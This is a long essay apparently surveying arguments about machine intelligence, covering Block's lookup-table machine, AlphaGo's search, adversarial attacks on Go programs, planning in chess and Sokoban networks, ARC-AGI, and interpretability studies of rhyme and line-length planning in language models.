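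Maudlin is right that the same answer can be better evidence in one case than in another. A good exam result is evidence of a student's ability partly because no student could have memorised millions of pages of similar questions and answers. A language model has trained on at least that much text. This is a reason to test the model on new questions, but it doesn't show that a model that answers them well lacks intelligence.

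Maudlin goes further, saying that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point at issue. A short description of how Block's machine works is enough to convince most people that it isn't intelligent. A description of a language model's training doesn't have the same effect, because it leaves out how the trained network reaches its answers.

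The same gap weakens an argument in *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026). Vannacci says that we don't yet fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, whereas we know that language models work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", which he thinks explains what they do without any need for intelligence. He thinks that showing a machine was intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. This standard is too high, since a complete neural explanation of human behaviour wouldn't show that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could reply that people don't have to pass the test because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then the test isn't really about whether a mechanism explains the behaviour.

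In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser objects that the definition used by Chen and colleagues can't distinguish intelligence from mimicry. If you define gold as a yellow metal, you can't use that definition to prove that you've found gold and not pyrite. This is a fair criticism of any definition that mentions only performance, and it is close to Block's. Feser adds that we already know computers only mimic intelligence, because their methods are designed for mimicry. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks would not be real magic even if real magic existed.

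The comparison works for magicians because everyone agrees that sleight of hand is not magic, but people disagree about whether computation can produce intelligence. Feser's main reason for thinking it can't is that computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. This is a claim about understanding, and it needs its own argument.

Other critics say that the behaviour is less similar than it looks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that companies increasingly train their models on test questions or very similar material. They also describe an experiment by Loru and colleagues (2025) in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models' ratings often matched the people's, but the models tended to stay confident when the evidence was thin or contradictory, while the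 people became less sure or declined to judge.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that similar outputs can hide very different processes. But the experimenters found the difference by looking at more of the output, including how confident each answer was. Their finding is a reason to test behaviour more widely, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. Block's Martians also illustrate that a different process isn't necessarily a worse one.

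Inferring abilities from behaviour is harder with machines because their abilities come in unfamiliar combinations. A person who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, so we rarely check. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others. If they are right, success on one task is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues, concludes that human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

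### Could AlphaGo or a language model be a lookup table?

Some critics think language models are a lot like Block's machine. *Against LLM reductionism* mentions the charge that these models are "just retrieving things from a massive look-up table".

If a system can receive only finitely many inputs and always gives the same output to the same input, a lookup table listing every input with its output could in principle reproduce its behavior. This is true of AlphaGo's policy network, and of a language model that accepts texts up to a certain length and always picks the most likely token. If Block is right about the senses, it is also roughly true of a person for an hour. The important difference is between a system that actually stores its answers and one that works them out when it needs them.

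A trained network can't store a separate answer to every possible input, as a comparison with GPT-3, an older language model, shows:

| System | What it stores | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Block's machine, with 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns | About 10⁹⁰ replies | About 10⁹⁰ conversations |
| AlphaGo's policy network | About 4 million weights | About 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal board positions |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion weights | About 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens |

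A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different texts of 20 tokens. GPT-3 could accept texts about a hundred times longer than that. Newer models are bigger, but no amount of extra hardware would close the gap between a model's size and the number of possible texts.

The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of these inputs would never come up. Almost all strings of 20 random tokens are gibberish, and most legal Go positions look nothing like a real game. A much smaller table might be enough if the system stored common inputs and responded to each new one with the answer to its closest match. The number of weights alone can't rule this out. In Go, however, a difference of one stone can change which move is best, so the closest match's answer will often be a bad one.

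A better test is to compare a network's errors on examples it trained on with its errors on new ones. Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who will win, on positions from complete games between people. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those positions but 0.37 on positions from games it had not trained on. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one stone and have the same winner, so the network had learned to recognise particular games and recall how they ended. They then trained a network of the same design on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. With this data the network generalised instead of memorising, and its errors were 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

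Language models also do both. They can recite famous poems word for word, which is much like using a lookup table. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study of medical tests by Gu and colleagues (2025) in which models still gave accurate answers when key information was missing from the question, but became unreliable after minor changes. The accurate answers must have come from something other than the missing information, such as memory or a clue in the wording, so, like Jones's chess, they are misleading about the ability of whoever produced them.

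But a system can recite some things without reciting everything, as people do with poems. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, more than 400 million for each of GPT-3's weights. If a model of that size reliably added such pairs correctly when someone chose them at random, it could not have memorised the answers. It would need some method of adding, though we couldn't tell from the test which one it used.

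A system that doesn't rely on stored answers may still fall well short of intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention a classic experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted photographs they had never seen, so they weren't just remembering individual pictures, but the result doesn't show that they could reason about people.

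It also matters whether the entries in a table are complete answers or steps that can be reused. A child who adds in columns remembers that 7 + 5 is 12, so a small lookup table is part of the method. The child uses the same few facts for sums of any length, whereas a list of complete answers would have to be a hundred times longer for each digit added to both numbers. Suppes's rat, with its four links, and Gemini, with its 2,027 rules, likewise reuse a small table. Block's machine has to store a complete reply for every conversation because it never uses one entry to work out another.

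## Is AlphaGo intelligent, or only skilled at Go?

AlphaGo works out its moves instead of looking them up, so it isn't a version of Block's machine. But a pocket calculator works things out too. Someone who denies that AlphaGo is intelligent can say that a single skill, however impressive, is not enough.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A program could find the best move in Go by following every line of play to the end of the game, but there are far too many lines for any computer to search. A player typically has about 250 legal moves to choose from and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ lines. Silver and colleagues reduced the search with neural networks. The policy network lets the search skip most moves, and the value network lets it stop before the end of the game.

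Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's policy network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an online server, until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time in games not used in training. A version trained further by self-play beat this one in more than 80% of their games, yet AlphaGo's search worked better with the weaker network. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people choose a range of promising moves, while self-play trains a network to favor one.

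For each move *a* in a position *s*, the search keeps track of the probability *P* that the policy network gave the move, the number of times *N* that the search has tried it, and the average score *Q* of the lines that began with it, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In each round, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + 5 × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)),

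where *N*(*s*) is the total number of tries for all the moves in that position. The part after *Q* is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has not tried much. Suppose there are only three legal moves and the search has been through the position 100 times:

| Move | *P* | Tries | *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.3 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
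| C | 0.1 | 6 | −0.20 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

AlphaGo tries B next, although A has the better average. Suppose the value network scores the position at the end of this line at 0.5, and the quick playout from there ends in a win, which counts as 1. AlphaGo gives the two equal weight, so the line scores 0.75 and B's average rises from 0.05 to (24 × 0.05 + 0.75)/25 ≈ 0.08. B still has the highest total, so the search will try it again. But if time ran out now, AlphaGo would play A, because it plays the move it has tried most often.

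The version of AlphaGo that played matches kept state during a game by saving the relevant part of its search tree from one turn to the next. It also went on searching between inputs while its opponent was thinking.

### The match against Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against the European champion, Fan Hui, who won two of the five faster, informal games. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, who held 18 international titles. Go experts had expected Lee to win (Vincent Carchidi, *Do submarines swim?*, 2022), but AlphaGo won four of the five games.

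The best-known move of the match is move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge than professionals normally would at that stage. Some commentators first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's developers later said that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000.

That number makes it hard to explain the move as imitation of human players. By the formula above, a move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of only 0.05 even after the search has visited the position 10,000 times. The search would have examined the move seriously only after the alternatives had turned out poorly, and would have kept returning to it only if the results were good. The match version may have differed in its details from the published one, but the move must have owed more to looking ahead than to the policy network's initial estimate. The search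 was not infallible, though, and Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, which AlphaGo answered badly.

### How strong is AlphaGo without search?

A strong player's first impression of a position is often right, and a strong network's immediate output often is too. In the 2016 paper, AlphaGo's policy network had an Elo rating of 1,517 when it played alone, compared with 2,890 for the full program on a single machine. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of the time.

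AlphaGo Zero, the next major version, learned without any human games. DeepMind (2017) reported that it began with random play and went on to beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared several programs in one tournament, including AlphaGo Zero's network playing the move it gave the highest probability, with no search at all:

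| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 rating points here. If the scale held over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. But it would also win more than a third of its games against the earlier program that beat the European champion, even with that program using its search. The later network, reacting immediately to each position, came close to the strength that had required a search across many machines in 2015.

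During training, AlphaGo Zero played practice games and ran a search of 1,600 rounds before each move, guided by its current network. The search usually selected better moves than the network alone, so the training software adjusted the network to match its move probabilities more closely to the search results and its prediction of the winner to the actual outcome. The improved network then guided the next searches. With each cycle, the network learned to give answers immediately that the program had previously needed a search to find.

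People learn in a similar way when they work through a type of problem so often that they start to see the answer. But AlphaGo Zero did not learn things in the order people do. Beginners at Go soon learn about ladders, long forced sequences in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders surprisingly late in its training, after many things that people find harder.

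Chess networks can also play very well without search. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the chess engine Stockfish to score moves, then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The transformer plays the move with the highest predicted score. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster strength, but only 2299 against other programs. It was also rated 2299 in a separate tournament, where Stockfish was rated 2711 at the setting used to produce the training scores. Based on those tournament ratings, Stockfish would be expected to score about 91% against the transformer.

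### Does a network without search look ahead?

The ratings measure how well these networks play but not how they choose their moves. A network might recognise thousands of patterns that tend to go with good moves, or it might do something like a search within its layers.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. The network is a transformer that processes each square as a language model processes a token. Each square has its own list of numbers at every layer, so the researchers could check whether a square's numbers held information about a future move to that square.

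In one chess puzzle, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. A black pawn captures the knight, and a white rook then moves to h4 for checkmate. To a player who saw only the first move, it would look like giving away a knight. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it computes for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook won't move there until White's next turn.

To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, in which a small change, such as an extra piece, affected which move was best. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it again on the original with the numbers for one square at one layer replaced by those from the altered version. Replacing the numbers in the tenth layer for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of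 50% to 13%. Of the other squares, excluding the altered one and the one where the first move lands, even the most influential lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a component that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cutting the connection between those two squares, one of about 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple classifier to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network had random weights, so the classifier wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

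These results cover a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500, after removing those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela's network got wrong. Selecting difficult puzzles was reasonable because they wanted to know whether the network ever looks ahead, but they can't say how often it does so in an ordinary game. They also followed only one line of play in each position, whereas a search has to compare several.

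*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found further evidence of look-ahead in the same network. The network appears to consider several lines of play and to be able to process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, although this depends heavily on the position.

The network can look ahead and still not play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the solution partway through its layers and then drop it. The paper attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. Human players sometimes do the same, for example when they work out that a queen sacrifice wins but can't bring themselves to play it.

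A newer version of Leela's network is even stronger. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, using a single pass for each move. Five games are too few to show much more than that it plays well.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

The strongest evidence that a network can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a program that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a search procedure or a model of what its moves would do. Unlike Leela's network, the program has a memory that it carries from one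 move to the next and updates three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, they trained simple classifiers to read from the program's memory whether it would later step onto the square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a route ran into an obstacle and the program replaced it with a longer one. The plans the researchers read from the program's memory became more accurate when they made it wait five turns before moving.

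They then changed the plans in levels with a short route, which the program normally takes, and a long one. They added numbers to its memory that, according to the classifiers, stood for never using the squares on the short route and for setting off along the long one. This should have had no particular effect if the arrows were only a by-product. The program solved the level by taking the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random numbers of a similar size. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the change worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random numbers.

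This is good evidence that the program's internal plans guide what it does. The evidence that the program evaluates those plans is weaker, consisting mostly of examples in which a plan changed for what looks like a good reason. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether an ordinary network could learn to plan in an ordinary environment, since Sokoban's grid fits this network's design unusually well.

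A network without search can therefore form a plan or a prediction before responding to its input, even when nobody programmed it to, so in at least some positions it is wrong to call such a network unmediated. AlphaGo's original policy network might still be unmediated, since these experiments examined other networks playing other games. But Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban player with a residual network, the type AlphaGo Zero uses, which makes it somewhat more likely that Go networks plan too.

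### Beating a superhuman program by playing badly

AlphaGo's successors can lose to opponents that play Go poorly, even though one would expect a program that looks ahead well to punish weak play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. The same method worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

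In the best-known form of the attack, KataGo surrounds some of its opponent's stones with a ring of its own. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring, while KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late to save its stones. Beginners learn early to notice when a group of stones is in danger. KataGo usually detects this too, so its networks have presumably learned something that works for the shapes in normal games but fails for some large rings. Search doesn't fix the problem because it uses the same networks to choose which moves to examine and to score the resulting positions.

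Defences have helped only a little. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried further training of this kind and a different network design. Some of their defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained to beat them, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

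People have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and plenty of good chess players have lost to a simple trap, so a blind spot doesn't show that a player is unintelligent. How a player responds to the loss is more telling. A professional who lost a large group this way would want to know why and would watch for rings in the next game. KataGo's weights don't change when it plays, so it can fall for the trick as easily the hundredth time as the first. It avoids the mistake only if its developers notice the losses and retrain it.

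### Does AlphaGo have insight?

The philosopher Marta Halina argues in *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AlphaGo has one important part of creative problem solving, judged by the standards researchers apply to animals. An ape that stacks boxes to reach a banana might have found the solution by trial and error, or it might have tried out the possibilities in its head first. Psychologists treat the second as a sign of insight. Halina thinks AlphaGo's tree search counts as the second, since the program tests moves on an internal board before it plays one. But she doesn't think AlphaGo can use what it knows in a new kind of situation, as some animals can.

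One advantage of Halina's argument is that she doesn't invent a special test for machines. But one could object that engineers wrote the search procedure, so any insight in it is partly theirs. The objection is weaker against Leela's network or the Sokoban program, which learned to look ahead without anyone writing the procedure.

Carchidi is much less impressed by AlphaGo. He thinks people mistake its play for the same kind of thing as human strategy because they underestimate the human mind. Following Chomsky, he attributes this to "methodological dualism", the practice of studying the mind by worse standards than people would accept for anything else in nature. Nobody thinks a child learns to have an immune system, he says, yet many researchers assume that children get language mainly from experience.

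He gives several reasons why AlphaGo doesn't strategize. Even AlphaGo Zero, which its developers said began as a blank slate, had a tree search, the rules of Go and the board's symmetries built in. AlphaGo can only play Go, and only on a standard board, whereas people can draw a board in the sand and play with pebbles. Human speech also suits a situation without being caused by it, and nothing about AlphaGo's choice of moves resembles that freedom.

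Carchidi can't easily count AlphaGo's built-in knowledge against it, because he thinks human intelligence also depends on a rich inborn structure. He can object that AlphaGo's structure is useful for so little, and he does. The example of the pebbles isn't quite fair either. Recognising pebbles as stones is a job for a camera and some software, and a person who plays by post is still playing Go. A change in the rules would be a better example, because a person can understand a new rule and start to work out how it affects the game.

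Carchidi also endorses Chomsky's remark that asking whether machines think is like asking whether submarines swim. On this view, "strategize" is an everyday word with no precise scientific meaning, so it is pointless to argue about whether it applies to a program. If that's right, Carchidi can still say that AlphaGo's planning differs from a person's in ways that matter to science, but he can't also claim that science has shown AlphaGo isn't strategizing.

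### When does a skill count as intelligence?

Halina and Carchidi agree that AlphaGo's abilities are too narrow, and both Legg and Hutter and Chollet have tried to state exactly what a narrow system lacks. Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as

ϒ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that give limited rewards. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An agent gets credit for doing well anywhere, but a simple environment counts for more than a complicated one.

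AlphaGo does extremely well in one environment, Go against an opponent, which is not simple. If the shortest program for that environment were 1,000 bits long, the environment's weight would be 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), so even perfect play would add next to nothing to AlphaGo's score. In most other environments, AlphaGo would have no sensible way to respond and would get only whatever reward its moves happened to bring. A trivial program that learns which of two buttons gives more reward might do well in an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long. That environment would have a weight of 1/1,024, so the trivial program could score higher than AlphaGo.

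Ranking a button-pusher above AlphaGo seems odd. The ranking comes from the weights, which halve with each extra bit, and nobody can calculate them exactly because no program can compute *K* in general. Someone could reject these weights and still agree that an intelligent system has to cope with more than one environment.

This formula doesn't penalise fixed weights as such, so a program with fixed weights could score highly if it did well in many environments. But an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to find out from what has happened so far. For that it needs internal state that can adapt, whether in the weights or elsewhere, and an agent without any would usually do badly.

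For Chollet, skill is only the product of intelligence. He measures how efficiently a system turns what it starts with into new skills. Leaving out some details, each task contributes roughly

value of the skill × *GD* / (*P* + *E*),

and a system's intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is high when the task requires handling situations that differ a lot from the ones seen in training. *P* is the relevant knowledge built into the system and *E* is the relevant experience it receives. If two systems reach the same level at the same task, and one of them needs a hundred times as much knowledge and experience as the other, it gets a hundredth of the credit.

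After training, AlphaGo scores zero on this measure. Its weights no longer change, so it acquires no new skills, and its search tree stores only facts about the current game. The version that played Fan Hui couldn't adjust to a small change in the scoring. Its value network had trained on games in which White got 7.5 extra points for moving second, so Silver and colleagues had to use non-standard rules when they gave opponents a head start.

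The training process scores better, because it does produce new skills. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, used the same method to learn chess and shogi as well as Go. But it trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so learning one didn't help it with the next. The process also needed a lot of experience. The strongest AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million games against itself, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. On Chollet's measure, the training process would get some credit, but much less than a human professional.

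A human Go champion can learn some law, so it is a weak defense of AlphaGo to say that being good at Go doesn't make the champion good at law either. A better defense is that intelligence doesn't require lasting learning. People with severe amnesia can be unable to form new long-term memories, yet they can still follow an argument or solve a puzzle they have never seen. Fixed weights alone therefore don't show that AlphaGo lacks intelligence. The defense still fails, because a person with amnesia can take in a new kind of problem while working on it, and AlphaGo can't.

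It is less clear how narrow game networks are within their own game. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a chess transformer without search can handle positions unlike those in its training by combining what it has learned. Chollet's *GD* counts this kind of difficulty in a system's favor, though the positions are still chess positions.

### Does the objection apply to language models?

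Chollet's objection doesn't seem to rule out language models, even though their weights don't change during a conversation either. A model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, and what it picks up affects everything it writes afterwards. In this respect it is more like the person with amnesia than like AlphaGo.

Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability. Each puzzle in the first of them, from 2019, shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. (The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover.)

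Language models did badly on the first test for years. Chollet reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on puzzles that the organisers keep off the internet, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this version on some of the published practice puzzles. Later models have scored higher.

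A language model's weights don't change while it works on a puzzle, so it has to infer each new rule from the examples in its context. Success at inferring these rules is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't learn anything new after training.

Someone who shares Chollet's view can still object that the test measures only part of what he meant to measure. His formula divides by all the relevant knowledge and experience that went into a skill, and a language model has seen an enormous amount of text and possibly many similar puzzles. A high score shows that the model can now work out new rules from a few examples, but it gives little information about how efficiently the model acquired that ability.

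Language models and game programs have nearly opposite strengths. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 and 3444 for the chess engines Stockfish and Leela. According to the paper, no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older model, plays at around 1700 by simply continuing the record of a game. But a language model that is worse than Leela at chess can explain the rules to a child or play a variant the child has just invented.

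The charge of narrow skill is therefore strong against AlphaGo but weak against current language models. It still applies to language models in that their improvement doesn't last by default. A model that works out a new game during a conversation has to start again in the next one, unless the software saves its notes or the company trains it further. People normally retain what they learn without anyone else's help, though they forget a good deal of it.

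## What happens inside a language model between prompt and word?

High scores on new puzzles show that a language model can infer a rule from a few examples, but not how it gets from the examples to the answer. A critic may still suspect that the model has no plan or representation of its subject, and only continues a text the way such texts usually continue. Researchers can now test part of that suspicion by looking inside the network.

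### What "stochastic parrot" meant

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known version of the charge. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. The model's text therefore has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. On their account, the text seems coherent because people automatically look for a speaker's intention behind words they understand.

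The paper criticises large models for their environmental impact and financial cost, among other things, and for the harm that this illusion can do. In one case from the paper, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The output was fluent and gave the police no sign that it was wrong. Emily Bender, a linguist, told Tech Brew (2021) that the metaphor was about not being fooled when a computer produces well-formed English.

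Bender explained the "stochastic parrot" metaphor further in a 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). She prefers to base it on the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, rather than on the bird, which undoubtedly has some kind of inner life. Models can write new sentences and still fit the metaphor, because "stochastic" means that the repetition is random, following probabilities, and so not word for word. One interviewer then raised a version of the parity argument, recalling a philosophy professor's joke that he, too, thinks one word after another. Bender answered that people who know a language always take in form and meaning together, whereas a language model has only the form.

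This answer works against the parity argument only if the model has nothing but form. The 2021 paper infers this from the training data, but knowing what a system was trained on isn't enough to know what it learned. Whether a system without intentions can mean anything by its words is a question about understanding. But the paper also claims that the model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world, and experiments can test this by checking whether a network represents anything beyond the words themselves.

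### Finding a representation and changing it

Researchers study language models in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues studied a chess network. They look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that accompanies a particular concept, such as the state of Texas. Then they change the pattern and check whether the output changes as it should if the model was using it. This test is necessary because a network can contain information that it never uses.

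Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret, since most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate parts of the first with units that are easier to label. In the version that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the second network takes the numbers *h* that enter part of a layer and calculates

*z* = *f*(*Wh* + *b*),

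where training has set *W* and *b* so that most entries of *z* are zero for any given text. It then uses *z* to reconstruct what that part of the layer would have produced. Each entry of *z* is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a related method with 30 million features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, had released in 2024. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The researchers found that features for Texas were active as the model produced this answer. When they suppressed these features and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model identified the state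 as a step towards the answer and did not rely only on having learned that "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together.

A direct link between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain that result, because the prompt still said "Dallas". The model must have been using something that stood for the state. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the critic's explanation was partly right about the same answer.

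The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The second network also copies the first imperfectly. The changes to the output are better evidence than the diagrams because the researchers produced them in the real model. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, whose weights are private, but they can try similar ones on models that anyone can download.

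### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of that line and then look for a word that rhymes.

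Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break in the carrot poem made "habit" the likely ending and changed the words leading up to it. Changing the features at any other token had no effect on the ending. The researchers also activated an unrelated word, "green", at the line break after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymed, but it made sense and led naturally to "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the activated word 70% of the time.

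The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the others, or their method may have missed the plans.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word later and shapes the words it writes before then. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin early, but that isn't planning in their sense, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

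Hanna and Ameisen tested whether language models plan a noun before choosing the article in front of it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the planned noun is "accountant" and "a" if it is "bookkeeper". They tried such sentences on five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help.

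In couplets, however, the same models showed hardly any planning of this kind. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but that rhyme didn't shape the rest of the line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested couplets in three open families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained classifiers to read the coming rhyme from the model's numbers at the line break, which worked well for the largest model in each family. Then they replaced those numbers with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme:

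| Model | Rhyme readable at the line break? | Effect of swapping the numbers there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | New rhyme in up to 63% of attempts |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none |

Qwen and Llama had the information at the line break but did not use it. They relied instead on the last word of the first line, and swapping the numbers that represented that word changed the rhyme. The figure for Gemma is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) could also change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models by adding numbers partway through the model's computation. According to Ma and Rui, though, most of those models also relied on the last word of the first line.

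So the result about Claude holds for at least one other model, but not for language models in general. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama is more than twice as big as Gemma. The plans researchers have found inside a single pass are also short, covering a noun one word ahead or the end of a line. People plan much more than that when they plan an argument.

### Keeping track of the end of the line

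Many of the texts that models train on, such as old emails and court rulings, start a new line after a fixed number of characters. To predict the break, a model has to know how long the line is so far. But it receives tokens, not letters, and isn't told the line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the study that Alexander cites, explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

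In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. It has to estimate the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in this one, subtract, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

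The model represents the 150 possible counts as points along a twisting curve within about six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinct without taking up much room. If it stored the count as one number that grows along the line, neighbouring values would be hard to tell apart unless the number could become very large. Giving each count its own independent direction would use up 150 dimensions. The line's width lies on a similar curve. Parts of the network called attention heads rotate one curve against the other, so that the two align when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with slightly different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of the space left.

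Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the curve by replacing the numbers for a count of 42 with the average numbers for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a new line. When they deleted the six dimensions, its predictions became much worse at line breaks and hardly changed elsewhere. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up with open models and found similar features, each responding most strongly around a particular position.

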